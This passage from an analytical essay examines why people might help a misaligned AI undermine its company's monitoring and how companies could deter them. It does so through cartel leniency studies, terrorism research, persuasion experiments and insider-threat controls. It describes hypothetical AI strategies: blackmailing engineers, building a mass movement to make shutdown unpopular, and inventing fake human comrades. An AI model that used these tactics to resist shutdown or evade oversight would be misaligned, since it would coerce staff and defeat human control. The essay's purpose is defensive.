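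Many of the people Hendrycks criticises have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Users of the movement's forum raised several objections in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One wrote that effective altruists are almost obsessed with preventing human extinction. Utilitarians may also want humans to stay in control because they doubt that AIs can have wellbeing, or fear that AIs would suffer. The same user complained that Hendrycks rejects impartial concern for everyone mainly because he finds its conclusion unwelcome, and pointed out that slave owners would have objected to it for the same reason.

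Another user's objection matters more for deterrence. The user argued that someone who wants AI systems to flourish still has to make sure they have the right goals, because a misaligned AI might pursue goals that don't include anyone's wellbeing. On this view, a consistent utilitarian should refuse to help a misaligned AI. A third user replied that such an AI might still be very good at maximising its own wellbeing. The disagreement suggests that a misaligned AI would have to convince a utilitarian either that its success would be good for others or that its own happiness would outweigh the harm it caused.

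In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander answers a different accusation, that AI companies talk about extinction to help their businesses. He replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Their earlier warnings make it unlikely that they are indifferent to extinction, but a person could fear a bad AI and still welcome being replaced by a good one.

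Hendrycks is one of several critics. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, says the effective altruism movement is too open to handing the future to AI. A witness told Canadian MPs, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. The witness also mentioned money and the thought that somebody else will build it anyway, so this critic did not see belief as the only motive.

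### The argument over ceding control

In November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (Mills, 2026, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*). The report cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he had also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

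Rival executives had been saying the opposite in public. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that people should have agency over the future. Altman's views may have changed. The Nation (2026) cites a 2017 blog post in which he argued that merging with the machines was humanity's best chance of surviving superintelligence.

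Amodei rejected the Axios report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants humans to surrender their free will, and arguing that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern but sees a case for letting it drive cars or design cancer drugs. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making different products. Axios told Castro that it stood by its reporting. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that the reply did not address Amodei's earlier remarks on the topic.

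Neither side in this dispute defended secretly helping an AI. An employee who thinks a future government should let AI systems make some decisions has no obvious reason to leave a monitoring program switched off now. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, so an employee who helped Claude undermine it would be working against company policy, whatever their colleagues thought about the distant future.

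Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described an attitude that might affect deterrence more directly. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that much of the industry expects AI to take over running companies and governments. According to Ball, people share this "silent consensus" because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball finds the idea hateful and later turned the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which gives Ball's own views and not necessarily OpenAI's.

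If Ball is right, the belief could weaken deterrence even among people who do not support the AI, since anyone who expects it to take control before they can be tried has less to fear from the law. But most of the people Ball describes probably expect a slow and legal transfer of power, which would leave the courts working for years. Ball also gives a reason to doubt them, which is that people who shared the consensus five or ten years ago would probably have expected today's AI systems to cause much more unemployment than they have.

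*The third option in alignment*, a forum essay, describes believers who would put an AI in power themselves. It assumes that voters would never agree to be ruled by an AI and that politicians would not give up power, so only a small group at a leading AI company could do this. The group would need expert knowledge and "absolute belief", and might train a model to deceive people and seize control. One reader thought that the believers would probably expect a privileged place under the AI's rule, perhaps as a priestly class. If so, they would be working for a reward, as paid helpers do, and might lose interest if the AI had nothing special to offer them.

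The essay's claim that there is no defence against such a group is too pessimistic. Its members would still have to hide a large training project from colleagues, and any of them could back out or confess.

### How an AI might build a movement

An AI could try to win over part of the public instead of recruiting a few insiders. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* considers an AI that understands people very well but cannot copy itself elsewhere or take control by force. Its developers might shut it down if it tried something obviously dangerous, so it tries to make a shutdown unpopular with as many people as possible.

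The movement starts with people who readily adopt new and fanatical beliefs. The essay estimates that they make up 25–30% of the public, based on a general impression of history. Once the movement is big enough, companies and politicians find it useful to court its members. Others then join because opinion has shifted or they see an advantage. By this stage, the AI's supporters may be able to get the rules changed so that the AI no longer has to break them.

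The same message has to appeal to all these people. True believers take it as a kind of religion. More practical people treat the religious language as a metaphor for a successful partnership between humans and AI. The most cynical supporters understand it as an offer to side with the AI because it will win anyway. People in each group have a reason not to correct those who take the message more literally, because the simpler version is useful and seems roughly true.

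Cynics who supported the AI only as long as they expected it to win would be more like paid helpers than committed ones, even if they repeated the slogans. A visible setback could drive many of them away, while the believers might stay and some could become more determined. The movement could therefore become smaller but more fanatical, and its size would be a poor guide to how many people would take risks for it.

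The essay's author raises several objections to the plan. It needs a long period in which AI can influence millions of people but cannot improve itself very quickly or take over infrastructure. It also assumes that one AI is far ahead of the rest, since rival systems could argue against it. Trying to influence the public might be as risky for the AI as trying to escape, though the author thinks a subtle campaign could avoid alarming anyone. A commenter added that an AI company might run such a campaign for its own benefit, with no misaligned AI involved.

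A mass movement would also be a slow way to find an insider. Suppose an AI persuades a million people that it deserves freedom, and one in 10,000 of them would risk prison to help it. That gives it 100 committed helpers, but probably none with access to the monitoring. If it also persuades 50 of the 500 people with access, the chance that at least one of them would take the risk is about one in 200. These numbers are invented, and an AI could improve its odds by choosing whom to approach. But the example suggests that a movement would be better at supplying votes and money than insider access.

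### What AI persuasion can and cannot do

An AI could probably argue well for such a movement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and then rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

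The table shows how much each group of human persuaders shifted opinion compared with a non-political chat, and how much more the AI shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | Extra effect of the AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

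Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI came to support it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Changing someone's opinion is much easier than making them willing to sacrifice something. Someone who moves from 40 to 53 on a scale of agreement has gone from mild opposition to mild support, and most people don't act on such mild opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues did test one real action, and their AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. This shows that AI can persuade people to give money, but giving to a well-known charity is legal and most people admire it. A helper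 would have to do something illegal that friends might find appalling.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's existing views. It made people less confident for up to 21 days but showed no sign of making them more confident. If the same is true of views about AI, it might be easier for a system to make an engineer doubt the company's rules than to turn a sympathiser into a devoted supporter. Doubt might be enough if the AI only needed the engineer to ignore a warning, but it probably wouldn't be enough to make someone accept prison.

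These studies may overestimate how much influence an AI would have on the public. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes after people have had to see the messages. The researcher David Rand, whose work AIhub (2026) describes, says that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, which is a demanding condition. Many members of the public would close the chat window. AI company staff have less choice, because talking to the system may be part of their job.

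People are also harder to persuade when they know what a chatbot is trying to do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 participants, in which a short general warning reduced a chatbot's influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers showed people the chatbot's instructions before the conversation. This reduced its estimated effect by at least two points on each of the 60 issues tested, whereas a simple label did little. Staff at AI companies know better than most people that a system might try to persuade them, but that may not protect an engineer who already agrees with the AI and sees its arguments as a plea for help.

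### How these helpers would differ from terrorists and spies

None of these experiments tested whether an AI could create the kind of commitment found in militants. The evidence that believers are hard to deter still comes mostly from people whose circumstances were very different from an engineer's.

Many militants belong to peoples with memories of war, exile or occupation, and shared suffering is one source of identity fusion, the feeling of oneness with a group. An engineer may think a company is mistreating an AI, but has not suffered alongside it and has no relatives who did. This should make most committed helpers easier to deter than militants. It is less reassuring about people like Klaus Fuchs or Ana Montes, since Montes spied for Cuba without being Cuban.

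Most committed helpers would also have no group that meets in person, which might make them easier to frighten but harder to find. An exception would be several believers on the same team at an AI company, who could meet every day without attracting attention.

An AI might also invent comrades for a believer who has none. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes two incidents in which AI agents posed as people. In one, agents edited a wiki under its administrator's name with a Latin letter swapped for a Cyrillic one. In the other, agents in a UK government security test created fake human identities to manipulate people. A lonely believer could similarly join what seemed to be a group of ten friends and be its only human member. It is unknown whether such friends would inspire the same loyalty as real ones, and a believer who discovered they were fake might stop trusting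 the AI.

Militant movements often honour their dead and imprisoned members and support their families. A person convicted of helping an AI would have no such tradition to rely on, and their colleagues would probably be angry or embarrassed. Spies could at least hope for refuge in the country they served, but an AI could promise refuge only if it expected to win. Punishment should therefore frighten a committed helper more than a militant whose neighbours treat prison as an honour. This could change if a harsh sentence made a sympathetic first offender into a martyr.

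The difference most likely to make an AI's helpers harder to deter than spies is that the AI could talk to them at any hour and answer each doubt as it arose. A spy's handler may see the spy only a few times a year. Fuchs said his outlook changed as he got to know people at Harwell. If he had talked to an AI every evening, it might have noticed the change and argued against it.

Hackenburg and colleagues, however, attribute an AI's persuasive advantage to the amount of information it can produce quickly, and the evidence does not show that the advantage comes from tailoring its appeal to each person. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. An AI company can also pause or retrain its system, a power American investigators never had over Cuban intelligence. A helper who found that the AI's views had changed overnight might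 no longer know what cause they were serving.

Technical staff usually have more to lose than militants do, including high salaries, company shares and careers that depend on trust. This makes them easier to deter, but less so if they expect their careers to end soon anyway. An engineer who earns $500,000 a year and plans to work for another 20 years would lose $10 million in pay if their career ended now. One who expects AI to replace them within three years would lose only $1.5 million. The same expectation would make a bribe more tempting, so it could weaken deterrence for paid helpers as well as for believers.

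## What can be done about each kind of helper

An engineer has little reason to fear dismissal if they expect to lose their career soon, or being taken to court if they expect the AI to win. A company can still make their help useless, however little they fear punishment.

### Making one person's help useless

In the earlier formula, a person helps when *w* + *sV* + *E* is greater than *pS*, meaning that pay, the hope of success and a sense of duty together outweigh the expected punishment. Denial lowers *s*, the chance that the help succeeds. Whatever their motive, an engineer without access to the monitoring program cannot switch it off, and one who needs a colleague's approval cannot do it alone. A believer who acts from duty might still try, but would probably fail and might reveal themselves.

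*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines how AI companies could protect the know-how behind their systems. It identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain that knowledge, and mainly recommends dividing it into compartments so that people see only what their work requires. It describes five levels of security. The lowest two mostly extend what careful companies already do, and the third adds insider-risk controls and separate networks. The highest two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work, and some of these measures might take years and need government support.

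That report is about theft, and an idea is easy to steal because a person can pass it on in a short conversation. It should be easier to stop an engineer from switching off a monitoring program, because the engineer has to use software that the company can set to require a second approval.

Bridgeman's master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *A Survey of Methods for Detecting Intentional Insider Threats Against Digital Systems* (2021), matches security measures to insiders' motives. Bridgeman considers insiders who act for money easier to deter than most, and says deterrence does not work on ideological insiders. The thesis therefore recommends limiting the damage they can do. It recommends that two people approve every major change to a critical system, and that the second know enough to judge whether the change is necessary. It also recommends that nobody audit a system they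 run. Many of the most damaging cases involved an organisation's only system administrator.

These judgements are drawn from earlier studies, and Bridgeman notes that little real-world data on insiders is available. Martin and Mercer say that many established personnel security practices rest on limited evidence. They report that most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, so vetting new staff does not remove the need to control what people can do later.

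The two-person rule gives no protection against people who help out of belief if they know who agrees with them and can choose their own approver. The company should therefore assign the approver, preferably from another team. Suppose that 50 engineers can approve changes to the monitoring program and two of them are committed helpers. If the company picks the second approver at random, a helper has a 1 in 49 chance of getting the other one. If ten of the 50 would help, the chance of getting another helper is 9 in 49, or about 18%. An AI could also defeat the rule by bribing or blackmailing two people, but it would need more money or more secrets than it would for one, and it would run twice the risk of approaching someone who reports it.

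A company can also depend less on any single system. Frey and Luechinger argue in *Three Strategies to Deal with Terrorism* (2008) that an attack achieves little in a decentralised society, because other centres can take over from the one hit. By analogy, a company could have separate teams run several monitoring programs, so that switching off one would not stop the monitoring.

These measures have drawbacks. Bridgeman warns that staff who cannot easily get the access they need may look for ways around the controls, and that heavy surveillance can reduce trust and job satisfaction. Resentment is a motive for sabotage, so a company that watches its engineers too closely might drive some of them to the sabotage it was trying to prevent.

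### Leniency and rewards

A company can try to turn paid helpers against an AI by rewarding those who report that it approached them and promising leniency to those who confess first. The best evidence on such offers comes from cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Many governments let the first cartel member to confess escape punishment.

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) reports a laboratory test of this policy. Pairs of participants played competing firms and chose prices over many rounds. They could form a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices, then betray their partner by charging less. Some pairs faced no penalty, while others risked a fine. Under the leniency rule, a participant could escape the fine by reporting the cartel first. Under the reward rule, the participant who reported also received money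 from the partner's fine.

| Rule | Chances to form a cartel that pairs took | Rounds with a cartel in which a member reported it |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72% | Not possible |
| Fines only | 32% | 9% |
| Fines and leniency | 18% | 51% |
| Fines and rewards | 22% | 94% |

Leniency made cartels rarer and confessions far more common. Rewards led to even more confessions but did not reduce the number of cartels further, because some participants formed a cartel mainly to betray their partner and collect the reward. An engineer might similarly encourage an AI to offer a bribe, then report it for a reward. The cartels that formed under leniency were more stable than those that faced no penalty, perhaps because the less trusting pairs had stayed out.

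*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011) reports a second experiment, on why leniency deters people. In some versions the authority could not find a cartel by itself, so participants could be fined only if someone reported it. The fine was about ten times what a firm earned in a round of ordinary competition. Attempts to form a cartel were 26 percentage points less common with leniency than with the same fine alone. Raising the authority's chance of finding a cartel from zero to 2% reduced attempts by 16 percentage points without leniency but made no clear difference with it. Participants seem to have worried more about each other reporting the cartel than about the authority finding it.

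Real cartels are harder to study because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, analysed 20 years of American cases and found a pattern consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. In a study cited by Bigoni and colleagues, the economist Steffen Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence from the European Union's 1996 leniency programme. Confessions can also become less common. The OECD's *The future of leniency programmes* (2023) reports that leniency applications in its members' jurisdictions fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, although a later OECD summary says they were rising again in many places in 2022.

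Leniency should therefore work best on paid helpers who know about each other. Each would worry that another might confess, which raises *p*, the chance of punishment. An AI could avoid much of this problem by keeping its helpers from learning about each other. A lone engineer would have no human partner who could confess, and would mainly have to worry about what investigators could learn from the AI or its records.

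Believers may not distrust each other in this way. The participants in the experiments wanted money and knew that their partners did too, whereas two engineers who both think an AI is a captive might each be sure that the other would go to prison rather than talk. A reward might also insult them, as offers of money insulted people with sacred values.

Leniency can work on believers, however. Frey and Luechinger describe a 1982 Italian law that let courts substantially reduce the sentences of convicted terrorists who gave information that led to the arrest and conviction of others. They call it a great success because it gave the police detailed information that helped them break up cells of the Red Brigades, a left-wing militant group. But these people had already lost their freedom, and some may also have lost their faith in armed struggle. The law is good evidence that captured believers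 will sometimes inform, but not that the prospect of leniency would deter a believer from helping or lead one to confess before anybody suspected them.

Confessing is also harder than holding back. The National Academies' *Discouraging Terrorism*, a report by a panel of American social scientists after the attacks of September 2001, distinguishes deterrence from "compellence", which means forcing someone to do something. People who are deterred do nothing and never have to admit that they meant to act, while people who are compelled must visibly comply, which is more humiliating. A believer who has second thoughts might therefore quietly stop helping long before they were willing to report themselves to a security office.

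### Protection for people under threat

An engineer being blackmailed by an AI needs a safe way to report it. In the earlier example, the engineer helped because helping had an expected cost of $300,000, compared with $360,000 for refusing. Suppose the company could cut the AI off quickly after a report, reducing the chance of exposure from 90% to 30%. Reporting would then have an expected cost of $120,000, a third of the cost of refusing, and would be the best choice.

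The engineer would have less reason to report the threat after doing the first favour, because reporting would also mean admitting to an offence. If punishment were then certain and as bad as losing $1 million, reporting would cost the equivalent of $1.12 million, and the engineer would probably go on obeying the AI. An amnesty for people who report threats promptly would bring the cost back down to $120,000. It would have to cover the first favour, and staff would have to know about it before anyone threatened them.

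A company could protect staff from blackmail by making it clear that an affair or a debt will not cost them their job. This is inference, since cartel members and terrorists who confess are rarely being blackmailed, but the decline of blackmail over homosexuality among American spies offers some indirect support. A company cannot do much about what a spouse will think, so it should keep reports confidential.

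An amnesty could also attract false claims. An engineer who took $400,000 from an AI might do the work and then say the AI had threatened them. The company could ask for the threatening messages, require people to give up any payment, and refuse to cover anything they did after they had a safe chance to report. Each condition would make the amnesty harder to abuse but also give a frightened person another reason to hesitate to come forward.

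### Making it worthwhile to hold back

Leniency and protection are ways of getting people to stop. A company could also give people something of value that they would lose by helping. In the formula, this adds a term to the right-hand side, so that a person helps only if

*w* + *sV* + *E* > *pS* + *cB*

where *B* is the benefit of not helping and *c* is the chance that the person will actually receive it.

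For a paid helper, *B* might be a bonus or a secure job. Frey and Luechinger doubt that money would have much effect on committed people. They cite research showing that poverty does not make people more likely to join in terrorism, and that militants often come from better-off families. They think this is because these people care more about their political cause than their own income, and propose making it easier to pursue the cause by lawful means. One study they cite, of 130,000 people in 61 countries, found that when a country lost one point on a three-point scale of political freedom, its people became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to support revolution. But most comparisons between countries have found that terrorism is most common where freedom is moderate. Frey and Luechinger explain that freedom gives people lawful alternatives, but also makes it easier for extremists to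 organise.

In *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) compared rewards with punishments more directly. They used Reuters reports to identify the Israeli state's actions toward Palestinians from 1987 to 2004, and classed each as repressive, conciliatory or neutral. Repressive actions ranged from curfews and arrests to killings, while conciliatory ones included lifting a curfew, agreeing to talks and withdrawing from a town. An average month had about 18 repressive actions and eight conciliatory ones. They then tested whether the number of each predicted the number of Palestinian attacks in the next month, allowing for attacks in the previous four months.

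Repression did not reduce attacks in any of the three periods studied. In the Second Intifada, the uprising that began in 2000, each extra repressive action was followed by about 2% more attacks the next month, and each extra conciliatory action by about 5% fewer. In the First Intifada, which began in 1987, and in the calmer years between the two uprisings, a few conciliatory actions went with more attacks, and only larger numbers went with fewer. Across all months, attacks began to fall as conciliatory actions rose above eight a month, but it took about 16, twice the monthly average, to bring attacks below the level estimated for a month with no conciliation.

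Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that making only a few concessions led Palestinians to doubt Israel's sincerity and encouraged militants to push for more. Once Israel had made enough gestures toward Palestinians in general, fewer attacks followed in two of the three periods, but concessions to militants, such as releasing prisoners, were followed by fewer attacks in only one.

Israel may have made more concessions when it already expected calm, and controlling for recent attacks only partly deals with this. Israel also took at least one repressive action every month, so the study cannot show what conciliation would achieve alone, and it does not recommend giving up punishment. The result is compatible with the finding that demolishing the homes of suicide attackers reduced attacks, because a broad count of repressive actions could easily hide the effect of one that worked.

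The formula shows why sincerity matters. The earlier believer with a sense of duty still expected to gain $700,000 by helping, against an expected punishment of $300,000. Suppose the company promises never to delete the AI system, which would be worth $1 million to the believer. If they think there is a 50% chance that the company will keep its word, the promise is worth $500,000 and they hold back. At 30%, it is worth only $300,000 and they help.

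A company's promise to preserve the system would deter someone from helping only if helping put that promise at risk. Someone who expected the company to preserve the system even after an attempted escape would have less to lose by helping, although the promise might also make the escape seem less urgent.

A believer may distrust any promise from a company they regard as the AI's jailer. The National Academies panel faced a similar problem with terrorists, who tend not to believe their enemies, and recommended working through more credible third parties. An AI company might do this by depositing a copy of the system with an independent body, or by letting outside researchers check how it treats the system.

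### Helping people to leave

Some people who have started to help an AI will have doubts, and a company could make it easier for them to stop. Several governments and charities run exit programmes for members of violent movements. Some of these are deradicalisation programmes, which try to change what people believe, for example through debates with religious scholars. Others aim only to get people to stop taking part, and offer counselling, housing or work.

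Many programmes report that few participants return to violence, but most evaluations do not compare participants with similar people who did not take part. Participants are often volunteers, who may already have been leaving their movement. If 3% of a programme's graduates committed another terrorist offence, that would be no better than the general rate for released terrorists in England and Wales.

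A proper trial would need about 1,500 people in the programme and 1,500 outside it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the programme halved the rate from 3% to 1.5%. The recent Belgian study had only 407 people. Researchers could measure beliefs or contact with old comrades instead, but people who want to leave prison early have a reason to give favourable answers.

Earlier research on why militants leave, and why some go back, is a better guide to what might help. In that research, disillusionment and personal ties mattered more than jobs, so a committed helper might benefit most from talking to someone who takes their concern for the AI seriously and can show them where it has misled them. The company would learn more by demanding names, but might get more people to stop if it let them leave without informing on friends.

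### Lawful outlets for concern about AI

Some sympathisers might never help an AI if they had a lawful way to act on their concern. An engineer who could complain about an AI's treatment to someone able to change it would have less reason to leave the monitoring off. In the formula, a lawful outlet is a benefit of holding back. It might also reduce the sense of duty, *E*, because people are less likely to feel obliged to break the rules when they have a permitted route.

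Anthropic has taken a small step of this kind. Business Standard reported that on 8 October 2026 the company announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, which took effect on 12 November. The ban covers only extreme cases and does not apply to ordinary frustration, research or dark themes in fiction. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status (whether their interests matter for their own sake). The rule binds users, so it would not address the concerns of an engineer who thought the company itself was holding the models captive. But it does show sympathisers that the company treats the question as open and that they can raise it without being dismissed as cranks.

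Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, believes that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In December 2026, TechSpot reported that he had called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. His objection is about how AI systems would behave, so a company could partly meet it by giving its staff a way to raise concerns without training its models to demand better treatment. But a misaligned AI could still quote the company's policy to an engineer as proof that it deserved help.

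Official concern for the AI's welfare could also create more sympathisers. Suppose that 50 engineers with access to the monitoring program sympathise with the AI and that 2% of them would help it, giving an expected one helper. If a welfare policy doubled the number of sympathisers but cut the share who would help to 0.5%, the expected number of helpers would fall to 0.5. If the share fell only to 1.5%, the number would rise to 1.5. Nobody has tested which outcome is more likely.

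The Israeli results are a reason to avoid token gestures, although the comparison is distant. A welfare office that never changed anything might persuade a sympathiser that lawful methods had failed.

### Matching measures to motives

In the table, "evidence" means researchers have observed a similar effect in experiments or among other offenders. "Inference" means the entry follows from such findings by analogy, or from the formula. "Guess" means the entry has little support of either kind. No entry is based on observations of people who helped an AI.

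| Measure | What it changes | Paid helper | Coerced helper | Committed helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access and two approvals | Lowers the chance of success, *s* | Inference: works | Inference: works | Inference: works unless the approver shares the belief |
| Leniency for the first to confess | Raises the chance of punishment, *p*, if helpers know each other | Evidence: deters partners in cartel experiments | Inference: works if it covers earlier favours | Evidence: some inform after capture. Guess: little effect before it |
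| Rewards for reporting | Adds a benefit, *cB* | Evidence: produces many reports, some of them contrived | Guess: weak while the threat remains | Inference: may insult |
| Protection and amnesty | Lowers the cost of defying the AI | Guess: attracts false claims | Inference: the most useful measure | Guess: little effect |
| Sustained concessions to sympathisers | Adds a benefit, *cB* | Guess: little effect | Guess: little effect | Inference: may help if people believe they will last |
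| Exit support | Weakens duty, *E*, or belief in the cause | Guess: little effect | Guess: useful alongside protection | Guess: may help those who already have doubts |
| Lawful outlets | Adds a benefit, *cB*, and may weaken duty, *E* | Guess: little effect | Guess: little effect | Guess: could reduce or increase the number of helpers |
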